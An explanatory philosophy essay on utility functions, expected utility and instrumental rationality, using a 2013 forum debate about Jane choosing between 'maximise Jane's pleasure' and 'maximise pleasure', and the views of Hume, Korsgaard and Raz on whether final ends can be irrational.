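# Instrumental rationality and the choice of a utility function in ideal agents

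## What are a utility function, instrumental rationality and an ideal agent?

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, given what it wants and what it believes. The standard model has two parts: an objective, which theorists write as a utility function, and a rule for pursuing that objective under uncertainty. Skill in pursuing the objective is called instrumental rationality. Philosophers disagree about whether an agent that always chooses the best available means to its objective, and never contradicts itself, could still be irrational for having the wrong objective. In 2013, readers of the *Decision Theory FAQ*, an online guide by crazy88 and a co-author, argued about this using an imaginary woman called Jane. They debated whether "maximise Jane's pleasure" or "maximise pleasure" was the more rational objective. Much of this disagreement depends on what the terms mean, and several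 of them have misleading everyday senses.

### Preferences and numbers

In this literature, an agent is anything that can deliberate and act, usually a person. It chooses between acts, and each act combines with the state of the world, which the agent may not know, to produce an outcome. Someone deciding whether to pay $100 to insure a $100,000 house against fire has two possible acts, two possible states (fire or no fire) and so four possible outcomes. To prefer one outcome to another is to judge it more desirable or more worth choosing. Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson use roughly this definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), though they note that many economists have used "preference" to mean only a disposition to choose.

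A utility function assigns each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. In *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, the philosopher Daniel Hausman gives the example of Jill, who lists her options on lined paper, with better ones on higher rows and equally good ones on the same row. She then numbers the rows however she likes, as long as the numbers increase up the page. The numbers show only the order of her preferences, so theorists call such a function ordinal.

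An ordinal utility function, which only records the order of Jill's preferences, is not enough to rank gambles. Steele and Stefánsson compare two gambles at even odds, one between outcomes numbered 2 and 4 and the other between outcomes numbered 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first gamble looks better. But Jill could renumber the 5 as a 10 without changing the order of the outcomes, and the second gamble would then look better, with an average of 5. To rank gambles consistently, the numbers must also represent how far apart the outcomes are.

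Frank Ramsey in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, derived those distances from people's attitudes to lotteries. Suppose someone likes the idea of a holiday in Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. We offer her a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery between the other two cities, and raise the chance of Cardiff until she is indifferent. If that happens at a chance of 3/4, Bangkok lies three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff, so it scores 0.75 if Amsterdam scores 0 and Cardiff scores 1. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that if a person's preferences over lotteries meet a short list of consistency conditions, there is a function that scores outcomes in this way, and she chooses as if she were maximising its expected value.

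Expected utility, then, is the average utility of an act's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

EU(act) = p₁ · u(outcome₁) + p₂ · u(outcome₂) + … + pₙ · u(outcomeₙ)

The *Decision Theory FAQ* gives the example of a person with no money who can take $1 million for certain or a gamble with equal chances of $3 million and nothing. The gamble has the higher average payoff, $1.5 million. But the first million would change her life more than the next two would, so her utilities might be 0 for nothing, 1,000 for $1 million and 1,500 for $3 million. The sure million then has an expected utility of 1,000, and the gamble has 0.5 × 1,500 + 0.5 × 0 = 750. Taking the sure million is therefore rational under expected utility theory.

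### Why the zero and the unit carry no meaning

The figures 1,000 and 1,500 are measurements in one respect. Here is the same choice with her original utilities, with each utility divided by 100 and then increased by 5, and with numbers that keep the order but widen the gap at the top.

| | Original | Divided by 100, plus 5 | Same order, new gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| $1 million | 1,000 | 15 | 1,000 |
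| $3 million | 1,500 | 20 | 3,000 |
| Expected utility of the sure million | 1,000 | 15 | 1,000 |
| Expected utility of the gamble | 750 | 12.5 | 1,500 |

The middle column describes the same agent. If we multiply every utility by a positive number a and add a constant b, each act's expected utility changes from EU to a · EU + b, because the probabilities add up to one, so the ranking of acts stays the same. This change is called a positive affine transformation. A person's preferences determine a von Neumann-Morgenstern function only up to such a transformation, much as the same temperature can be given in Celsius or Fahrenheit. The last column describes a different agent, who would take the gamble.

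Rescaling preserves the ratios between gaps in utility. In both of the first two columns, the utility of the sure million lies two thirds of the way from that of nothing to that of three million. This means she would give up the million for a chance at three million only if the chance of winning were better than two in three. The number 1,000 does not represent a fact about her preferences. The zero point doesn't either, as Lara Buchak stresses in her survey *Decision Theory*, so the sign of a utility does not show whether an outcome is good or bad.

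Comparisons between agents fail for the same reason. Steele and Stefánsson imagine two people with identical preferences over the three cities, including the same 3/4 lottery. One loves Cardiff, while the other thinks it only the least bad of the three. The same utility function represents both people, but this doesn't justify saying that sending one to Cardiff would produce as much satisfaction as sending the other. The same problem arises with two utility functions that a single agent might adopt. A score of 900 under one and 3 under the other does not show that the agent does better under the first, since multiplying the second function by a thousand would reverse the comparison without changing any of the agent's choices.

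### Utility, pleasure and utilitarianism

Until the early twentieth century, most writers took utility to be a psychological quantity, often pleasure minus pain. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* traces a lasting confusion to Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill, who used the word "utility" in connection with two claims they were sympathetic to. One was the ethical claim that only pleasure and pain matter, and the other was the psychological claim that people ultimately act only for the sake of their own pleasure and pain. In modern decision theory, utility is a record of preference. Hausman insists that it is not something people seek or accumulate. If Jill chooses a banana over an apple, she does so because she prefers the banana, for whatever reason, and not because it contains more utility. Its higher utility number just represents that preference.

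The separation matters because it shows where a fault lies, if there is one. A woman who gives up some of her own comfort to relieve the pain of others does badly by the standard of her own pleasure, but she has picked effective means to what she wants. A critic who thinks only self-interest is rational must therefore find the fault in her goals. If utility meant pleasure, the critic would have to say that she fails to maximise utility, which misdescribes her. The textbook's other case is a person in an abusive relationship who does degrading things because she has been manipulated into badly wanting to please her partner. Including that desire in her utility function does not mean endorsing it. One can still think that she should have different desires, though it is disputed whether that "should" belongs to rationality, or to ethics or concern for her.

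Utilitarianism is a moral theory. In its usual modern form, an act is right if it produces the greatest total welfare, counting everybody. An agent can maximise expected utility without being a utilitarian, as a miser might. Utilitarianism also requires adding up welfare across people, and von Neumann-Morgenstern utility functions cannot provide such a sum because different people's functions have no common unit.

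A utility function need not be about pleasure, although both objectives in Jane's case are. U_J is "maximise Jane's pleasure", and U_A is "maximise pleasure", counting every being that can feel it. A function that scored outcomes by the number of postage stamps in existence would equally be a utility function. U_A resembles what a classical utilitarian would want. It assumes that the pleasures of different beings can be measured on one scale, which would have to come from facts about pleasure because preferences alone do not provide it.

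### Means, beliefs and ends

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) defines someone as instrumentally rational insofar as she adopts suitable means to her ends. Epistemic rationality means holding consistent beliefs that one's evidence supports. Someone can be instrumentally rational without being epistemically rational. In the entry's example, a drinker wants a gin and tonic and believes that the bottle in front of her holds gin, but it holds petrol. Mixing the petrol with tonic fits both her end and her belief. Any irrationality must lie in the belief, and whether the belief is irrational depends on her evidence. A convincing label and a blocked nose might excuse her completely.

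A final end is something an agent wants for its own sake, while an instrumental end is something it wants as a means to something else. The essay *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* ("terminal" means final) formalizes this distinction. It describes an ideal decision system with four components, including a list of outcomes, a list of actions, and a utility function that takes only outcomes as inputs. The function assigns a number to the outcome "My sister lives" but not to the action "Administer penicillin", which has value only to the extent that it makes her survival more likely. A new belief about penicillin can therefore remove the agent's wish to administer it without changing its wish for the sister to survive.

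Everyone in the debate accepts that instrumental ends can be criticized. In Hausman's example, Peter prefers mouse droppings to carrots as a side dish. Under the economist's model of rational choice, that preference alone is not open to objection, but it becomes so if Peter also prefers being healthy to being ill. The hard case is one where Peter wants the droppings for their own sake and has no other desire that conflicts with this one.

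The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes expected utility theory as the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, although critics challenge its treatment of infinite values, incommensurable goods, imprecise probabilities and aversion to risk. Johanna Thoma's *Decision Theory* reports that it is commonly read as a theory of taking appropriate means to one's ends, "whatever those ends may be". Buchak points out that the theory is more than a definition, because when an agent cannot tell which act will bring about which outcome, the advice to take the means to its ends does not yet recommend any particular act. Maximising the probability-weighted average of utility is a proposal for how to interpret that advice, and one could reject it.

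Buchak also distinguishes two readings of the instruction to maximise expected utility. On the narrow reading, an agent must maximise the expectation of the utility function it has, while on the wide reading it need only maximise the expectation of some utility function. An agent whose choices do not fit its desires can satisfy the narrow instruction only by changing its choices, but it could satisfy the wide one by changing its desires instead, if desires can change. Even then, the instruction gives no reason to end up with one coherent utility function rather than another.

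### The ideal agent

crazy88 and the co-author divide decision theory into three. Normative decision theory is the study of what an ideal agent would choose, and they gloss "ideal agent" as "a perfectly rational agent, with infinite computing power, etc." Descriptive decision theory covers how people actually choose, and prescriptive decision theory how they might choose better. People who throw good money after bad, for instance, depart from the normative standard in a way that psychologists have documented, and some basic training in microeconomics makes the mistake less common.

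The ideal agent is a standard of comparison, so it matters what theorists have idealised. They give the agent unlimited computing power and consistent preferences and probabilities, but not knowledge of how things will turn out. A person in a hurry might sensibly follow a rule that looks only at each option's worst result, but the *Decision Theory FAQ* sees no clear reason for an agent with unlimited computing power to ignore information. The FAQ also uses an example from the philosopher Martin Peterson to show that a decision can turn out right and still be irrational. In 1700 King Carl of Sweden attacked a Russian army about ten times the size of his own force of 8,000, and won because an unexpected blizzard blinded the Russians. An ideal agent who wanted victory and knew only what Carl knew would presumably not have attacked.

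Steele and Stefánsson call normative decision theory a "minimal account of rationality", one that sets aside the question of which desires are appropriate. The FAQ's definition doesn't settle that question either, because it depends on what "perfectly rational" means. Readers can take the phrase to require good ends if they think rationality applies to ends, but not otherwise. *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (Briggs 2014) is similarly ambiguous when it says that the utility of an outcome measures how far it is "preferred, or preferable" to the alternatives. An outcome is preferred if the agent in fact ranks it higher, and preferable if it deserves the higher rank, which the agent could be wrong about.

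### Two answers

On the purely instrumental view, only means can be rational or irrational, and the utility function is taken as given. Philosophers usually associate this view with David Hume, who held that a desire cannot be contrary to reason. If the view is correct, an ideal agent could have any coherent utility function, including U_J, U_A and the one about stamps.

On the substantive view, some final ends are irrational, or rationally required, because of their content. Thoma observes that anyone who thinks some ends are irrational in themselves must regard expected utility theory as at best an incomplete theory of practical rationality. They must also explain what makes an end irrational. Buchak mentions two possible standards for the strength of a person's desires: whether it tracks what would satisfy her, and whether it tracks the good. Jane could easily meet one standard and fail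 the other.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on instrumental rationality describes a madman whose strongest desire is to set off a nuclear war and who knows that pressing a certain button will do it. Philosophers who disagree about the source of reasons can agree that his intention to press the button coheres with his aims. Those who derive reasons from desires must add that he ought to press it, while those who derive reasons from what is independently valuable will presumably deny this. Part of the disagreement may be about the word "rational". If it means coherent, the madman is rational, but if it means properly responsive to reasons, whether he is rational depends on where reasons come from. Defenders of the substantive view therefore have to show that in having this end he makes a kind of mistake that no ideal agent could make. Showing that the end is monstrous is not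 enough, because their opponents can agree that it is.

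## Is "maximise Jane's pleasure" more rational because it is easier to fulfil?

Neither of the objectives that readers discussed in Jane's case is monstrous, unlike the madman's, and an agent could pursue either without contradicting herself. One commenter suggested that "maximise Jane's pleasure" (U_J) has the advantage of being easier to fulfil than "maximise pleasure" (U_A). There are several ways to measure ease, and none of them gives an ideal agent a reason to prefer U_J. If ease did count in favour of an objective, instrumental rationality would cover the choice of ends, and nobody would need to show that some ends are better than others.

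### The exchange

In the guide by crazy88 and a co-author, Jane is choosing dinner at an unfamiliar restaurant. She can order monkfish, which will be very good or terrible depending on the chef, or a hamburger, which almost any chef can make edible. She can also order nothing and go hungry. The hamburger is better than going hungry whatever the chef is like. Its worst outcome is also better than the worst outcome of either alternative, so a diner who compared only worst cases would order it. The outcomes in the guide's table all concern Jane's meal and leave out any effect on the cow.

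A reader posting as davidpearce compared two temptations. In the first, Jane is out drinking with friends. She knows that tomorrow she will strongly prefer not to have a hangover, but she may give in to her more vivid wish to keep drinking. In the second, she may order a hamburger because her wish for one is vivid to her, although the cow has a much stronger preference not to have her throat slit. He argued that an ideal agent would satisfy the stronger preference in both cases. The agent might do so through perfect empathy or by impartially following a rule to satisfy the stronger preference, other things being equal, and he thought both would lead to the same choices.

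Another commenter, GloriaSidorum, replied that the cases are not really comparable. If Jane's utility function is U_J, she will refuse the drink, because avoiding a hangover gives her more pleasure than staying drunk. She will also eat the hamburger, because she will enjoy it and only the cow will suffer the painful death. When comparing the functions' instrumental rationality, GloriaSidorum thought U_J was easier to fulfil than U_A and therefore "better at fulfilling itself". The commenter then took much of this back. By GloriaSidorum's definition, instrumentally rational beings are better at fulfilling whatever utility function they have, not at choosing a useful one.

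davidpearce answered that a Jane who gives great weight to her own tomorrow and almost none to the cow is not an ideal agent, and that evolution explains why she finds this pattern of concern natural.

GloriaSidorum's reply also shifted the subject slightly. The original argument compared the strength of preferences, whereas U_J and U_A both measure pleasure. If a farmer killed a cow painlessly in her sleep, her only loss under U_A would be the pleasure she would otherwise have felt. A rule about preferences might also count a preference for staying alive, if cows have one. Pleasure is simpler to work with, though, and the question of whether an easier goal is more rational arises in the same way for both.

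### The two functions at work

Let h_i(x) stand for the pleasure, minus the pain, that being i feels in outcome x, added up over time. The two functions are then:

U_J(x) = h_Jane(x)

U_A(x) = h_Jane(x) + h_cow(x) + h_Bob(x) + …, with one term for every being that can feel pleasure

U_J is therefore one term in the sum U_A. In an example with invented figures, another drink gives Jane 4 units of pleasure tonight but reduces her pleasure by 7 tomorrow, while abstaining leaves her at 0. The hamburger gives her 3 units and reduces the cow's pleasure by 50. A plate of vegetables gives Jane 1. We assume for now that her choices affect nobody else.

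| Option | Jane tonight | Jane tomorrow | Cow | U_J | U_A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drink | +4 | −7 | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| Abstain | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hamburger | +3 | 0 | −50 | +3 | −47 |
| Vegetables | +1 | 0 | 0 | +1 | +1 |

With U_J, Jane abstains from the drink and eats the hamburger. With U_A, she abstains and eats the vegetables. The functions agree about the drink because it affects only Jane's pleasure, and they disagree about dinner because only U_A includes a term for the cow.

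Jane follows the same procedure with either function. She lists her options, works out the utility of each and chooses the one with the highest utility. If she were unsure about the hangover, she would weight the possible outcomes by their probabilities in both cases. Expected utility theory neither requires her to include the cow's term nor forbids it.

On this view, Jane makes an instrumental mistake when she chooses an option that scores lower than another available to her. If she has U_J and takes the drink, she scores −3 when she could have scored 0. If she has U_A and eats the hamburger, she scores −47 when she could have scored 1. If she has U_J and orders vegetables out of habit, she also makes a mistake, though she scores only 2 units less than she could have. An observer who saw her eating vegetables could not tell whether she had chosen well without knowing what she was trying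 to achieve.

Jane can have reason to keep drinking under U_A when she would go home under U_J, so U_A is not simply the more self-denying version of U_J. Suppose four friends would each get 1 extra unit of pleasure from the evening if Jane kept drinking with them. The drink would then score 4 − 7 + 4 = 1 on U_A, so Jane would accept the hangover for her friends' sake if she had U_A, but would still go home if she had U_J.

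The choice of dinner is also less certain than it seems, because the figure of −50 counts a cow's whole death as an effect of Jane's order, and one cow makes many hamburgers. If her order accounted for less than one twenty-fifth of the death, the cow's loss would be under 2 units, and the hamburger would score higher on U_A than the vegetables. Two people who both hold U_A could disagree about this, but they would be disagreeing about the effects of ordering hamburgers, not about whether ends can be rational.

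### What an agent needs to know to pursue U_A

Jane can use U_J only if she can compare her pleasure tonight with her pain tomorrow, since she has to weigh 4 against 7. To use U_A, she must also be able to compare her own pleasure with the cow's. The result under U_A depends heavily on the exchange rate between her units and the cow's, which has no effect on U_J. If each of the cow's units is worth only a hundredth of one of Jane's, the hamburger scores 3 − 0.5 = 2.5 on U_A, and she should order it.

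This changes only the cow's term, so unlike converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, it produces a different utility function and an agent who sometimes chooses differently. The instruction to "maximise pleasure" therefore does not specify one definite function until somebody supplies the scale, and the case of the two travellers to Cardiff showed that preferences alone cannot determine that scale.

U_A also raises questions that Jane can ignore under U_J. It counts every being that can feel pleasure, so she has to find out which beings can. She may be confident that cows can and much less sure about mosquitoes. She also has to estimate how much each creature feels, because one that feels very little adds very little to the sum. Finally, she has to decide how to account for cows that will exist only if people keep buying beef.

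Jane doesn't need to consider beings she cannot affect. Another reader had objected that an agent with a body can't take account of creatures on the far side of the universe. davidpearce replied that an ideal agent might prefer there to be no suffering beyond her cosmological horizon, the limit of the region she could ever influence, but need not consider it before acting. The formula for U_A gives the same result. Distant beings add some fixed amount k to the total whatever Jane does, so the hamburger scores k − 47, the vegetables score k + 1, and the difference is 48 for any value of k.

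All this makes U_A harder to apply, which may be what most people mean when they say U_J is easier to fulfil. An ordinary person with U_A has to rely on rough rules, such as never ordering beef, and may do quite badly by her own standard, while a sensible egoist with U_J could do much better by hers. But this difficulty is a reason for the person with U_A to find good rules of thumb, not to want something else. Similarly, a sailor who can't calculate the best route to Lisbon has reason to take an approximate one, but not to choose a nearer destination.

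An ideal agent has only part of this problem. She has unlimited computing power, so she can easily calculate a sum with billions of terms. She may still not know whether mosquitoes feel anything, but she can handle that uncertainty exactly as she would handle uncertainty about a hangover.

### "Jane's pleasure" and "my pleasure"

"Jane's pleasure" and "my pleasure" are different aims, though they are easy to confuse when Jane is the one who holds U_J. Her friend Bob could also hold U_J. He would then talk her out of the drink, hand her the last hamburger and go without dinner himself if that pleased her, because the function has no term for his own pleasure.

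Philosophers call an aim agent-relative if it refers back to whoever holds it, and agent-neutral if it does not. "Maximise my pleasure" is agent-relative, since it gives Jane the utility function U_J but gives Bob "maximise Bob's pleasure". If they both hold this aim, they will compete for the last hamburger, whereas if they both hold U_J, they will agree that Jane should have it. U_J is thus agent-neutral, even though it favours Jane over everyone else.

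If being easy to fulfil is a merit of U_J itself, then it is a merit whoever is choosing, and Bob has the same reason as Jane to devote his life to her pleasure. If their friend Carol gets as much pleasure from a cup of tea as Jane gets from a banquet, "maximise Carol's pleasure" would be even easier to fulfil, and Bob and Jane should presumably both devote themselves to that instead. I doubt that anyone attracted to U_J as a rational objective has this in mind.

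A defender could reply that ease depends on who is acting. Jane knows what she likes and controls what she swallows, so she can bring about her own pleasure more easily than anyone else's. This is a better argument, but it supports maximising "my pleasure" rather than U_J as such, and it doesn't hold for every agent. A singer with severe depression may be able to delight a full theatre every night but unable to enjoy anything herself, which would make her own pleasure about the hardest goal she could pursue.

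### Can ease of fulfilment be measured?

The simplest measure would compare the highest scores that Jane can reach, but scores under different utility functions are not normally comparable, because the unit of a utility function is arbitrary. At dinner, her best option scores 3 on U_J and only 1 on U_A. These two functions arguably share a unit, since both count pleasure, but the table leaves out k, the pleasure of everyone whom Jane does not affect. The full total for U_A is in the billions if billions of other beings are having a pleasant evening, and far below zero if most of them are in pain, so it does not measure how well Jane has reasoned.

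Because raw totals are no use, it is more promising to give every function the same scale, from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best:

score(x) = (U(x) − U_worst) / (U_best − U_worst)

Everything now depends on which outcomes we include when we look for the best and the worst.

Suppose we include only the feasible outcomes, the ones that Jane can actually bring about. At dinner, the hamburger scores 1 and the vegetables 0 on U_J. On U_A, the vegetables score 1 and the hamburger 0. An ideal agent with U_J orders the hamburger and gets 1, and an ideal agent with U_A orders the vegetables and also gets 1. The result is the same for any function that distinguishes between the options at all, because an ideal agent always chooses the best of what is available. (If the function gives every option the same number, the formula divides by zero and there is no score.)

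The tie holds under uncertainty as long as we score choices rather than results. Jane may order the monkfish because she has good reason to trust the chef, and still get a terrible meal. If we apply the formula to the expected utilities of her options, she gets full marks because she picked the option with the highest expected utility.

This measure is good for comparing agents. Someone who holds U_A and absent-mindedly orders a hamburger scores 0 where an ideal agent would have scored 1, and GloriaSidorum's definition of instrumental rationality concerns that gap. The measure can also show that a person with a weakness for hamburgers would fall short less often if she held U_J. However, it cannot show that one function is better than another for an ideal agent, because all ideal agents get the same score.

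The claim that U_J is easier to fulfil makes most sense if we include outcomes that are merely imaginable. A thoroughly pleasant life for one woman is much less remote than bliss for every creature in the universe. But someone has to decide which imaginable outcomes to include. Suppose we add two outcomes to the hamburger and the vegetables: a bout of food poisoning worth −10 units to Jane and a superb curry worth +10, neither of which affects anyone else. The hamburger now scores (3 + 10) / 20 = 0.65 on U_J, while the vegetables score (1 + 47) / 57, or about 0.84, on U_A, so U_A is easier to fulfil by this test.

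Suppose we add an outcome in which everyone on Earth is in bliss, worth 90 units to Jane and a million in total. The hamburger's score on U_J then falls to 0.13, and the vegetables' score on U_A falls to about 0.00005. U_J is now much easier to fulfil than U_A, although Jane has the same options as before and makes the same choices.

Including every possible outcome would avoid the arbitrariness only if pleasure has an upper limit, because without one there is no best outcome and the formula cannot give a score. If there is a limit, the score for U_A mainly measures how far the world is from the best possible outcome, which is hardly a fault in the agent's reasoning.

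Another participant in the 2013 discussion noticed a worse problem. Any measure that rewards fulfilment should avoid giving the highest score to an agent with a nearly empty utility function. For example, a utility function could assign 1 to every outcome in which at least one star exists and 0 to every other outcome. Measured against imaginable outcomes, an agent with this function gets the maximum score whether she drinks or abstains, and whether she eats the hamburger or the vegetables. No plausible human aim could score as well. If ease of fulfilment made a utility function more rational, ideal agents would all want things like the existence of at least one star. They would then have no reason to avoid a hangover, or to do anything else, so a theory of instrumental rationality would have no mistakes to identify.

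It can be sensible to want less. Someone who is miserable because she will never be a concert pianist may do well to give up the ambition. But the benefit is relief from misery, which she already wanted. If she cared only about playing concerts and didn't mind being miserable, giving up the ambition would gain her nothing she now values, however easy her new aims were to satisfy.

### By what standard could Jane choose a function?

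GloriaSidorum spoke of choosing a "useful" utility function, but a thing can only be useful for some purpose, and the word doesn't specify one. Suppose Jane holds U_J and, just before dinner, someone offers her a pill that would replace it with U_A. If she takes the pill, she will eat vegetables and get 1 unit of pleasure, and the cow will lose nothing. If she refuses, she will eat the hamburger and get 3 units, and the cow will lose 50. She could judge whether to take the pill by the function she would have afterwards, the function she has now, or some standard independent of both.

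Jane cannot decide whether to take the pill by using the function she would have afterwards, because either choice will seem right once she has made it. If she takes the pill, she will judge by U_A and be glad, since her dinner scores 1 and the alternative would have scored −47. If she refuses it, she will judge by U_J and also be glad, since her dinner scores 3 and the alternative would have scored 1. She would likewise have no complaints after taking a pill that made her care only about the existence of stars. Calling a function "better at fulfilling itself" relies on this standard, so it gives her no basis for choosing between the two functions.

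If Jane judges by her current utility function, she should refuse the pill unless she is compensated, because it would reduce her own pleasure by 2 units. If she had started with U_A, she should refuse the reverse pill because it would reduce U_A by 48.

On this approach, switching utility functions is an act with consequences like any other, so it falls within GloriaSidorum's definition, despite the remark that instrumentally rational beings are no better at choosing functions. An agent who is good at fulfilling her current function will also be good at working out whether switching to another would help to fulfil it, but she cannot learn this way whether she started with the right one.

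She might learn that from an independent standard, but its supporters have to say what it is. If it is the total welfare of everyone affected, Jane should take the pill. But if welfare is measured as pleasure minus pain, that standard is the same as U_A, and a Jane who holds U_J will want to know why it should govern her choice. If the standard is her own welfare, she should refuse the pill, and a Jane who holds U_A can ask the same question.

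Some participants argued that a function like U_A may be irrational because agents who spend their resources on satisfying others will tend to lose out to agents who do not, and so will not last. This is a prediction about which agents will survive, and it is not clear why it should move an agent who doesn't care about surviving. It doesn't favour U_J either. Natural selection favours leaving copies of one's genes, and davidpearce pointed out that the theory of kin selection predicts that a person would lay down her life for two brothers or eight cousins. Doing so would not maximise her own pleasure. He added that evolution may have given us a self-centred outlook because it was useful to our genes, but that this is no reason to build that outlook into a theory of rational choice.

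His own proposal was that the standard comes from knowledge. He told another commenter that the issue was "which preferences or interests to include in a utility function", and he thought that an accurate picture of the world would settle it. Jane's wish for a hamburger seems more important to her than the cow's wish to live because she feels only her own wish, and he regarded this as a limit on her perception that has no bearing on what matters. If he is right, a Jane who holds U_J is making a factual error, and even someone who thinks that ends are beyond criticism would have to agree that an ideal agent does not make factual errors.

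## Can a final end be irrational?

Suppose, contrary to davidpearce's proposal, that Jane has all her facts right and still holds "maximise Jane's pleasure" (U_J). Her reasoning is then at fault only if a final end can be irrational in itself. David Hume thought that no end could be. Many of his followers overlook an implication of this view, which is that people who knowingly ruin their own lives need not be irrational either. The arguments against Hume are strongest when they concern very odd ends, such as not minding agony so long as it comes on a Tuesday. They are much weaker as arguments that Jane should prefer "maximise pleasure" (U_A) to U_J, or the reverse.

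### Hume on reason and passion

Hume, in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), argued that reason can never oppose a "passion", his word for desires and emotions. He held that we use reasoning to work out relations between ideas, as in arithmetic, and to discover what causes what. A merchant adds up his accounts with someone because he wants to know what sum will pay the debt. Nobody would care that one thing causes another if they were indifferent to both. Reasoning can therefore direct an existing desire but cannot create one. Only a contrary impulse could hold a desire back, and reasoning alone produces no impulses.

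Hume also argued that no passion can be contrary to reason, because to be contrary to reason is to misrepresent something, and a passion doesn't represent anything. A belief can be false because it is a kind of copy of how things are. But when Hume is angry, he wrote, his anger no more refers to some other object than his being thirsty or more than five feet tall does. People do call a passion unreasonable when it rests on a belief in something that does not exist, or when it leads them to choose means that will not work. Hume thought that even then the fault lies in the belief.

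Hume accepted that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger, or to choose one's own total ruin to spare a stranger some slight uneasiness. He also accepted that it is not contrary to reason to prefer one's "own acknowledg'd lesser good" to one's greater good.

Hume's remark about preferring one's own lesser good matters more for Jane than his famous example of the scratched finger. In the figures used earlier, another drink gives her 4 units of pleasure tonight and takes away 7 tomorrow. Suppose she knows this, cares about tomorrow only half as much as tonight, and drinks. Most people would call her imprudent and therefore irrational. A strict Humean can agree that she is imprudent but not that she is irrational, because U_J is not her utility function at that moment. By the function she does have, the drink scores 4 − 3.5 = 0.5,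 which is better than abstaining. Hume's account therefore does not support the view that U_J is the rational default and only U_A needs defending, since on his account a woman who looks after herself sensibly is no more rational than one who destroys herself for a stranger.

Hume explained why prudence so often passes for reason. Some desires, such as the love of life, kindness to children and a general wish for what is good, are usually calm. They barely disturb the mind, and we know them more by their effects than by how they feel. Reasoning is calm too, so people mistake these desires for it. In his account, a person has strength of mind when calm passions prevail over violent ones. Hume could therefore criticise Jane for lacking strength of mind, but not for reasoning badly.

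Hume probably did not hold the purely instrumental view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy repeats an example from John Broome, in which a man knows that his hotel is on fire and that he can escape only through an open window. He intends to live, yet he sits on the windowsill singing until the flames consume him. He has no false beliefs, so on Hume's account there is nothing for reason to correct. Many philosophers conclude that Hume was sceptical about practical reason as a whole, though Kieran Setiya has disputed this reading. Someone who holds the purely instrumental view thinks the man is irrational whatever his other ends are, which is more than Hume granted.

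### Accounting and prudence

One participant in the 2013 discussion defended the purely instrumental view after davidpearce asked whether someone who steals from her own pension fund is irrational. He replied that which preferences he included was his own business. He thought rationality was just "accounting", in which we do the sums and check whether the number is as high as it could be. Critics could still call his preferences immoral.

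This kind of accountant can fault the man on the windowsill because he could have scored much higher by his own standard, but she has to know what the pension thief wants before she can fault the theft. If the thief cares very little about her own old age, the theft is consistent with what she wants, and the accountant has to approve it, just as Hume would have declined to condemn it.

In *The Myth of Egoism* (1999), the philosopher Christine Korsgaard argued that a principle about taking the means to one's ends leaves open what those ends should be. She was objecting to a view, common among economists and philosophers, that a rational person maximises the satisfaction of her own desires and that this is nothing more than taking the means to her ends. A principle about means cannot direct anyone to prefer the greatest overall satisfaction to the satisfaction of one particular desire. The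 two often conflict, because the set of desires that yields the most satisfaction usually leaves some desires out.

Her opponents could reply that people who act against their own happiness do not really want what they choose, just as someone who mixes a martini with white vinegar, mistaking it for vodka, does not really want to drink it. Korsgaard answered that a heroin addict differs because, in one familiar sense, he obviously does want the heroin. Anyone who insists that he does not "really" want it is relying on an opinion about what it is rational to want, which the principle about means cannot supply. If he had only miscalculated, he would be mistaken, not irrational. Nobody could then knowingly violate the principle of prudence, so it would describe how people behave rather than how they ought to behave.

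Korsgaard was writing about the satisfaction of desires, whereas U_J is about pleasure, but the argument carries over. Jane cannot derive "maximise your own pleasure over your whole life" from "take effective means to your ends". If she has U_J, it is only one of the ends a person can have, and the accountant would help her equally with U_J or U_A.

### Coherence and reasons

Humeans and their critics often use "irrational" for different failures. The madman with the nuclear button was coherent, regardless of what he had reason to do. Coherence can also be narrow or broad. In another example from the Stanford Encyclopedia, a man who most wants to be healthy intends, out of habit, to have a cigarette, and so intends to light one. His intentions are consistent with each other but not with what he wants most.

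Philosophers who disagree about whether the madman ought to press the button hold rival theories of reasons. On a desire-based theory, a person has reason to do whatever would best satisfy her strongest present intrinsic desires, taken as a whole. On a value-based theory, her reasons depend instead on what is independently valuable. Desire-based theorists often call themselves Humeans, but they can criticise choices that Hume would not. If a woman chooses her total ruin when her strongest desires favour staying alive and solvent, she acts against her reasons on a desire-based theory, even if she has made no factual error.

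Both kinds of failure seem real in the examples from Raz's *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality* (2005). A would-be murderer cannot give himself a reason to poison his victim just by making the killing his goal. Yet if he has that goal and neglects the means to it, he is irrational in the same way as someone who neglects the means to a worthy goal. Raz also described Annabel, who cares only about her career and regards feeding her two-year-old child as no concern of hers. He found it hard to deny that she has reason to buy food for the child. Her plans may fit together perfectly, so whatever is wrong with Annabel is not a failure to match means to ends.

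Coherence does not require anyone to keep their original end, either. Suppose a ruler intends to stay in power and believes he can do so only if he intends to kill his rival. If coherence required him to form that intention, and he ought to be coherent, then he ought to intend a murder. Many philosophers avoid this conclusion by saying that coherence requires only that he give up his plan to stay in power, revise his belief, or intend the killing. On this view, as on Buchak's wide reading of expected utility theory, Jane can order the hamburger or give up U_J.

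The theories of reasons give Jane more guidance. A desire-based theorist would tell her to find out what she cares about most. If it is her own pleasure, she has no reason to take up U_A for its own sake, but if she cares a great deal about animals, U_J leaves out something she wants. A value-based theorist would ask whether the cow's pleasure has any value. If it does, Jane has a reason to take account of it even if she doesn't care about cows. The two theorists disagree about what Jane should do, not only about the word "rational".

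### Korsgaard's argument that means are not enough

Korsgaard (1997), in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, argued that the requirement to take the means to one's ends depends on there being reasons for the ends, which would be a problem for the purely instrumental view. Most philosophers think it uncontroversial that reason imposes this requirement, and they argue only about whether it imposes any others. Korsgaard asked why it imposes even this one, and concluded that it could not do so unless there were also ends that people are required to have.

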